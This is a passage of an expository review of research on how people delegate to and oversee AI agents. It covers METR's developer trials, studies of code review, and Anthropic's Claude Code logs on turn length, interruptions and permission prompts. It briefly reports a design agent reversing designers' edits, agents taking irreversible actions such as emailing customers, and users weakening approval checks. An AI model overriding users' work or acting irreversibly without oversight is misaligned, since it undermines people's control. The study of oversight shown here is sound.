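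The partial rewrites did badly partly because the model couldn't see the rest of the plan. A new step may make sense on its own but fail to produce the figure a later step needs. Showing the model the whole plan raised its score for adding a missing step to 37.8 per cent. For simple wording changes, partial rewrites did slightly better than full ones. The test also favoured full rewrites because their instructions named the exact steps to change, which a user who has only noticed that something is wrong may not be able to do.

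He and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is checking changes and fitting them together, and they recommend previews that show what an edit would alter. Although their participants had reported a strong habit of checking what AI tells them, and often checked intermediate results early in the session, they later accepted plausible answers without checking. Making editing easier can't compensate for this, and may add to the work of checking if it encourages more edits.

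### When designers hand off and when they join in

Visual design is harder to plan, because people often discover what they want by looking at a draft. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, built an agent that works step by step on the same canvas as the user in the design program Figma. Ten professional designers tried an early version. Watching its progress gave them ideas for improvements, but the agent couldn't tell their changes from its own and sometimes reversed them, so the designers stopped intervening while it worked.

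The researchers therefore built CLEO, which records who changed what and revises its remaining plan when the user's edits call for it. Twelve other designers, averaging about four years' professional experience, used CLEO for two web-design tasks and explained their behaviour the next day while watching recordings. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request. A turn could include several kinds of behaviour.

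| What the designer did during the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70.2% |
| Left the agent alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked at the same time on the agent's task or its output | 33.7% |
| Gave new instructions | 26.7% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.1% |

Designers handed work to the agent when they had something more important to do and already knew what it could handle. If they didn't know, they watched it work, often to the end, even when they saw something to correct. They tended to join in when they had no other work and found it easier to change the design than to describe the change. Some adjusted the spacing of one element to show the agent what they wanted. Others finished a step the agent hadn't reached, or copied a half-finished design and developed it separately.

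Better agents would remove some of these reasons to intervene. Designers stepped in because the quality of the agent's work dropped in 15.3 per cent of turns, and because of a misunderstanding in 10.6 per cent. But they also stepped in because they wanted an early look at the result (14.5 per cent), were ready to refine the details (9.8 per cent) or had a new idea while watching (4.3 per cent). Those reasons would remain even if the agent made no mistakes, unless it finished too quickly for designers to watch it work.

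The study had no comparison system, and the researchers didn't assess the finished designs. The percentages describe how twelve people used one slow, visible agent, and can't show whether working alongside it was better than waiting for it to finish. The designers were also trying an unfamiliar tool under observation, which probably made them watch it more than they would after a month of use.

Two other systems share control between the person and the AI differently. DuetUI uses the filters a person selects to guide the agent's later searches and recommendations, so the person can steer the agent without writing an instruction. In *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the AI runs the work and calls on the person for preferences, judgement or permission. Travel plans made this way by 16 people scored 87 per cent for accuracy, against 73 per cent when the person led the same model.

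### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

All these interfaces assume that a person can recognise a bad plan or a wrong result. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper that Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, proposes a rule called contract-first decomposition. Under this rule, a person or an agent may delegate a task to an AI agent only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part has a suitable check, such as a test that a program must pass.

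Checking an agent's work at each step is appealing because errors accumulate over a long task. If a task has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be right only about 60 per cent of the time. If a check on each part catches and corrects nine errors in ten, that figure rises to about 95 per cent. A reviewer who checks only the finished product would have to find the one bad part among ten, and the agent may already have built later parts on it.

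In the report on electric bicycles, the analyst could delegate the import statistics, because she can compare a sample with the official tables. She could also delegate converting the six definitions into one if she wrote down that definition first, and a program could rerun every calculation. But the 2030 demand forecast depends on a guess about Portuguese buyers, which can't be checked however the task is split. Under a strict reading of the rule, the analyst would make that guess herself, though she can't check it either. The rule identifies which parts of a job are hard to delegate safely, but it doesn't show that a person would do them better.

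Splitting a task can also introduce errors where the parts have to fit together. Many repairs to damaged plans in He and colleagues' benchmark failed because the repaired part didn't fit the rest. Ten 15-minute checks would also take two and a half hours out of whatever time the analyst saved.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a framework that draws on research about organisations, markets and computer security. It presents no experiment or working system, so its rule of splitting work until every part can be checked is untested. An experiment could give people the same agent and task, require half of them to follow the rule, and compare the two groups' errors and hours spent.

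### Small studies of short tasks

The studies with real users of Magentic-UI, AMBIPOM, CLEO and Human Tool mostly measured how people used and felt about the interfaces.

| Study | People | Length of the tasks | Compared with | Same tasks given to the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | 12 | Three tasks within an hour | Nothing | No |
| He and colleagues | 13 | About 8 minutes each | A version with fewer kinds of edit | No |
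| Son and colleagues | 12 | 30 and 40 minutes | Nothing | No |
| Tang and colleagues | 32 | 15 minutes each | The same model with the person in charge | No |

None of the four can show synergy, because none had the AI do the same tasks alone, for instance with a list of the traveller's preferences. Among the experiments with real people, only Shao and colleagues' included a comparison with an autonomous agent, and it had no people working alone.

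Short sessions also miss the effects Bainbridge worried about. People may read each request when they approve a dozen actions in an hour, but may stop reading after approving thousands over several months. Mozannar and colleagues left plan memory out of their user study because an hour was too short to test it, and they think measuring productivity would take long controlled trials. After weeks of practice, users might find the same features more useful or more irritating. Having to approve each addition to a shopping cart already bothered half the participants on the first day.

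Models change faster than researchers can run such trials. GPT-4o powered the agents in Magentic-UI's simulated tests and the planners in AMBIPOM and Human Tool, but much stronger models had replaced it by the time the 2026 studies appeared. When He and colleagues asked three models to write 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and 16 more that the software couldn't read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced 5. A diagram for repairing plans is much less useful when the model's plans rarely need repair. But a traveller who wants a quiet hotel will still need a way to tell the agent, and she may realise she wants one only when she sees the agent choosing a room above a bar.

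## Randomised trials of programmers with and without AI

Most of the interface studies used short tasks that researchers chose. Evidence from programming is better because developers keep detailed records of their work, and several research groups have followed them in their real jobs for months.

In an early trial by Sida Peng and colleagues, developers with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server 56 per cent faster than those without one. In three later field experiments with 4,867 developers, access to an assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) note that a basic web server is unlike most programming and probably resembles many examples in a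 model's training data. They also note that measures of output, such as completed tasks, can rise because people split the same work into smaller pieces.

### Sixteen developers on their own projects

Becker and colleagues at METR, which is best known for measuring the time horizons of AI models, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

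Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because the tasks were defined in advance, access to AI couldn't inflate the results by changing what counted as a task. Developers submitted each finished change as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the project, which another developer usually reviewed. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models available between February and June 2025.

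Across 246 tasks, developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (95 per cent interval +2 to +39 per cent). They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 143 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken 96. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent. The developers were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was mainly about how AI would affect their speed.

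Developers who were allowed to use AI could still work by hand, so the option would not have slowed anyone who always knew when AI would save time and cared only about time. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have knowingly accepted a slower method. But the developers believed they had saved time, which suggests that most misjudged whether AI would save time, much as Fügener and colleagues' participants misjudged which photographs to delegate.

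### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Waiting took only 4 per cent of their time, too little to explain the slowdown by itself. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took 9 per cent.

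The researchers examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it even when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which made it hard for AI to improve on their work, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. It was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions.

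At that rate, asking for a suggestion saves time only when prompting, waiting and checking together take less than 44 per cent of the time needed to write the code by hand. An expert working on a familiar project writes code quickly, so the limit may be a few minutes. Most developers also reported making major changes to the AI's code, which lowers the limit further.

The evidence on nine other causes was unclear. Developers wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, perhaps because they did more than they had planned or because the AI's code was wordier. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, but AI slowed those who had about as much as the others. The researchers found evidence against the remaining six causes, which included cheating and the use of outdated models. They call the whole analysis suggestive, because it divides 246 tasks into small groups.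 They also warn against applying the result to new or small projects, where AI may well save time.

### A repeat that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more varied projects. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported that with access to AI, returning developers took 18 per cent less time per task (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and new developers took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

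Both intervals include zero. The drop from +19 to −18 per cent also exaggerates the change, because the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second only the ten who returned.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to risk having to complete without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

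Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, or by 45 per cent. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks to the trial, it will find no saving.

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expected most from AI refused to take part | Too small |
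| Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help most | Too small |
| METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, because more people refused or withheld tasks |
| Developers abandoned some tasks they had to do by hand | Too small if these were the slowest tasks |
| Developers did other work while an agent ran | Too small if they counted that time towards the task |
| The quality of the finished work differed | Too small if work done with AI was better, too large if it was worse |
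| Developers chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents | Unclear, since time saved may not match value |

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It adds that refusals and withheld tasks affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. Loss of practice could bias the estimates upward. One developer compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If such developers have become slower by hand, the trial will show a larger gain than a comparison with their speed before they used AI.

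*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis of the data by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated that AI saved 6 per cent of time overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. This supports the view that withholding such tasks lowered the average. But 12 per cent is modest, so the true effect would be large only if the tasks or people missing from the trial gained far more than those in it.

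METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay. It might also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but more of them would decline to take part.

### No group of agents working alone

Both METR trials compare a person who may use AI with a person who may not, so they measure augmentation and can't show synergy. The first result rules out synergy in speed on those tasks, since developers were slower with AI than without it. If they had been faster, the trial wouldn't have shown whether they contributed anything beyond what the AI could do alone.

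Other field studies have the same limitation. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that randomised field experiments, a company rollout and studies of Italy's ban on ChatGPT all compared having AI with not having it. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticises the lack of good data on what people and AI can do as a team.

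Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and working alone could often write the core of a change, but typically left out documentation or tests that the project required. In early 2025, those agents still needed a person to finish the job. The trials don't show how far that remains true of later models.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

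Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were taking longer with AI but believed it was making them faster. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains. METR could inspect the public work of two people who claimed gains of at least tenfold, and judged that both had overstated them.

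The speedup from AI can differ from the value it adds because AI changes which tasks people do. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, use "Cadillac tasks" for those that people would never have done by hand but now do often because AI has made them quick. One of the two researchers began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. The apps would have taken him months by hand, and he had never thought they were worth that much work.

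METR studied 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand. These estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times the time staff had actively spent. METR treats these ratios as a loose upper limit on the gain in productivity. In a sample of eight pull requests, about half the estimated time was for work that the staff member would not have done without AI.

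The person with the largest saving averaged more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. A trial that times tasks one at a time could miss this advantage, though the extra tasks may again be worth less.

Measures of speed and value can differ widely. Suppose a developer spends half of an eight-hour day coding and half in meetings, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. She could finish her old day's work in five hours, a gain of 1.6 times. If she still codes for four hours and attends meetings for four, the new day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, which looks like a gain of 2.5 times.

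Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the gain in value lies between those two figures if the programmer divides her time optimally and doubling the amount of everything doubles its value. The lower figure leaves out the benefit of producing more code, while the higher one counts all the extra code as if it had been worth writing by hand.

The research organisation Epoch AI used a similar method to study 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8 per cent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced changes that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours by hand. The figure a year earlier was 2 per cent, but that was only about two days out of 101. Epoch AI regards its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

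### From code to released software

The gain of 1.6 times follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a share s of the original time and becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

If writing code takes half the time on a job and becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. A ten-hour job would then take half an hour of coding and five hours of other work. Even instant coding would only double the speed. In practice, coding's share may be lower. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) puts code-related tasks at 30 to 40 per cent of the time spent on a software project. Making them ten times as fast would make the project 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

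In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task by themselves.

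| Measure of output | Output after adopting the tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The same tools raised output by 30 per cent or by more than 1,600 per cent, depending on the measure. This helps explain why studies of programming disagree. The research reviewed in Wittig and Mailach's *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, but a typical study used only five.

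Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to later stages, such as review, that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can replace human effort at those stages, is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that every release needs a fixed amount of human work, as Amdahl's law assumes. In the example where coding is half the work, making coding ten times faster would increase output to about 2.0 times its original level, compared with 1.8 times under Amdahl's law. If coding became instant, output would reach no more than 2.5 times its original level.

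Human bottlenecks may not explain the whole pattern. AI often writes longer code for the same job, so counting lines exaggerates the initial gain. The researchers also did not assign the tools at random, so someone might have adopted an agent just before starting a busy project, although adopters and their matches had followed similar trends until then.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software, either. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

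### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

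Some of that increase might have happened without AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months, and got a more cautious main estimate of 1.46 times. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. But developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

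The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller ones. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the increase could have been due to chance. That difference fits METR's finding that large, mature projects limited what AI could do in early 2025.

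Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

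Quality did not suffer by the available measures. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If that holds up, much of the human review may have been unnecessary, and the bottleneck will ease as companies automate review. But these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain, both of which could take years to appear. The company also removed a barrier that others face by putting no limit on spending, and its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

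In public AI projects, review has declined mainly where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories and found that people other than the author still reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent.

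### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Programmers may also find it harder to check code that an agent wrote for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, a randomised study published in July 2026, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. The study compared an agent that edited the code directly with a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so that students using the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

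Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked. When everyone had to extend their code using only the chatbot, the students who had used the agent did only slightly better, even though they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse on this task.

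The students didn't know questions would follow, and a professional who expected to maintain the code might have read it more carefully. Students who copied and pasted their prompts or accepted edits automatically understood less, though they may also have been less interested in the task. The study compared two AI tools, so it doesn't show how well students would have understood code written without AI.

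At the company that doubled its output, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried an AI label by April 2026, and nearly a third of all pull requests had no human reviewer. In those cases, the developer who asked for the change was the only person who might have understood it.

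## What users of agents hand over and what they check

A pull request records finished work, but not how long the developer let an agent run, which decisions she left to it, or whether she read a command before approving it. Anthropic can see more of this in Claude Code's logs, and published two studies of them in 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a model read the sessions and worked from the grouped results.

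### How long an agent works before it stops

The first study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), measured the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn starts when Claude Code begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months.

The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

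Turn length is an imperfect measure of how much people delegate, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and a more ambitious job takes longer. Median turn length also combines established users with many new ones, who give the agent less freedom, so it could stay flat even if every user delegated more each month.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls the deployment overhang. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily, when they should have jumped in length with each new release if the models' ability were the only limit. The other is that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3.

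Neither finding shows how large the overhang is. Users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would turn a jump in ability into a gradual rise in turn length. An overhang would then appear after each release and shrink as people caught up. The staff figures show that employees got better results with fewer interventions, but not that they could have intervened even less without doing worse.

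Comparing turn length with METR's time horizon doesn't give a reliable measure of the overhang, because the horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task, while turn length is the time the agent runs. If an agent took 20 minutes over a job that would take a person five hours, the log would show a 20-minute turn. The 99.9th percentile turn was about 42 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was nearly five hours, but this doesn't mean that users allow the model only a seventh of the autonomy it can handle. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas a real job may stretch over several turns because Claude asks questions and users interrupt.

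Users can also have good reason to hand over smaller tasks. By the earlier calculation, delegating a five-hour task at the 50 per cent horizon saves time only if checking the result takes less than two and a half hours. Anthropic's data don't show how often users choose smaller tasks because checking would take too long and how often they do so because they underestimate the agent.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

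At the time of the study, users had to approve each of Claude Code's actions unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions.

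Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approval to supervision. Users who approve every step can correct the agent at the next prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt it, whereas those who let it run have to stop it to correct it. More frequent interruptions therefore suggest that experienced users still monitor the agent's work.

Users don't always interrupt to correct a mistake. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already received enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions. In the 91 per cent of turns without an interruption, the logs don't show whether the user was watching and satisfied or was away.

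The most experienced users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask users for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of these stops it offered a choice of approaches, and in 13 per cent it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

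The study also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that run on Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected a person where there was none. But some companies may review the finished work in ways that Anthropic can't see. About 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer.

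### Who makes the decisions

A user can let an agent run for an hour and still have made all the important choices beforehand. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) therefore looked at who decided what in about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

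On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Licklider proposed a similar division of labour in 1960, but he reserved planning decisions for people, and here Claude made about 30 per cent of them.

A typical session had about four turns. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and occasionally more than 100. The average was about 16 when Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and about eight when users made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

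Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. At 240 words a minute, a user would need ten minutes to read that much, or 40 minutes for a session of four turns. There is more to read when people run several agents at once. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees are instead building tools to help them monitor the agents.

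The model also rated users' expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can be an expert by this standard. She might tell Claude exactly which rules a script must follow to reconcile the accounts, and notice the month-end case it gets wrong.

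| Measure | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

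Verified success means that the model rated the user's goal as achieved and identified firm evidence of this, such as passing software tests. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. Profession mattered less, with verified success in about 30 per cent of sessions for people in software jobs and about 26 per cent for people in other jobs.

Experts hand over longer stretches of work partly because they do different work. The unadjusted figures in the table show a 140 per cent difference between novices and experts in actions per prompt. When Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the type of model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions per prompt, or about 41 per cent more over the four steps from novice to expert. Experts may still delegate more because they are better at describing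 what they want, or quicker to see whether they have got it.

### What a model can tell from a transcript

The link between expertise and success is less certain than the large sample suggests, because a model inferred both from the same transcript. When a session goes well, there are fewer misunderstandings, so the user may look more competent. When Claude has to keep correcting the user, the expertise rating falls, and the task may fail for the same reason. Comparing only similar tasks, as Anthropic did, doesn't solve this problem.

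Some of the evidence that a session succeeded also depends on how users write to the agent. In sessions that produced code, managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, but may also be more likely to confirm when they get what they asked for. The logs don't show whether anyone later used the code.

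Decisions are even harder to classify. Reporting a percentage of decisions gives the choice of a database the same weight as the choice of a file name. If Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks one, the user has made the decision, but recording it only as the user's choice leaves out that Claude wrote the list of options.

Anthropic checked some of the labels against data that Claude Code records automatically. Code had changed in more than 90 per cent of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports a label that is easy to assign, but no automatic record shows how expert a user was or who made a decision. The classifications matched those of a strong reference model in most sessions, though two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic also thinks some sessions may be too long and complicated for people to label reliably.

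The study also excluded sessions that ran without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity. Including them would probably lower users' share of decisions.

### Chat, browsers and work other than programming

Programmers may supervise agents in this way because software is easy to test. In the API data from the first study, software engineering made up nearly half of actions, and no other field exceeded a few per cent. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers a wider range of work.

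The index classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, such as "translate this document", or only sends back requests for changes. It classifies a conversation as augmentation if the user works on the task with Claude, asks it to check something or uses it to learn. Augmentation describes only how people work with the AI, so an hour spent revising an article with Claude counts as augmentation even if the article ends up worse than the user would have written alone.

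The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) gives shares for the chat service Claude.ai from January to November 2025. The marketing news site PPC Land reports the February 2026 augmentation share from the March edition.

| Month of the data | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| March 2025 | 55% | 42% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – |

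These figures show no steady move towards handing over whole tasks. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) took the January edition to mean that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs instead of putting them out of work. But the index counts conversations, so it can't show what happens to users' jobs.

Chat figures can also miss delegation that moves out of chat. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that coding tasks were moving from Claude.ai to the API, where most use was automated, according to Anthropic's full January report. People could therefore be delegating more while the chat figures stayed the same. The automated share of API use fell sharply in February 2026, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code breaks a job into many small requests, and the index labels each one as a separate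 task.

The latest edition, from June 2026, compares how people produce the same things in different products, but gives no overall split. Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or in Cowork, its agent for general office work, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Across all types of output, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of how much Claude decided by itself. About two-thirds of the difference arose because users left more to Claude on the same tasks, and the rest because they used the products for different tasks.

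So people will hand over writing as readily as code, at least in a product designed for delegation. The difference between the two products persisted when both used the same class of model. But users choose which product to use, and someone who wants an article written without discussing it may open Claude Code for that reason.

In both chat and Claude Code, experienced users did more than newer ones to redirect the work once they had seen some of it. In chat, people who had used Claude for at least six months were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to simply hand over an instruction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. They more often revised the work over several rounds. In Claude Code, experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more.

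Surveyed users who handed over whole tasks more often were about as likely as others to report that they learned more with AI. Anthropic linked answers from about 9,700 people to their usage, and 68 per cent said AI helped them learn more. These users were judging their own learning, and Anthropic acknowledges that skills can fade while people believe they are learning. The evidence from programming students is stronger because a test showed that they understood less of their code after using an agent.

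The available evidence on browser agents concerns which tasks people hand over. In an analysis that Anthropic cites, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined usage data from Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has a built-in agent. They found that productivity and learning tasks dominated. This fits the view that people delegate more than programming, but it can't show whether they plan the agent's work or step in while it runs.

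### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts for single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 were harmless. But many users deliberately avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

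People may reject plans more often than single commands because they have more to contribute to plans. Users of co-planning interfaces often edited plans to add their own preferences, and a user may likewise reject a plan that contains no errors because they want something else. Approving a single command involves judging execution, which most users have handed over to the agent. To judge it properly, they have to work out why the agent proposed the command and what else it might affect, and Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. Bainbridge saw much the same difficulty in asking people to monitor decisions they no longer make.

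### Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approval prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

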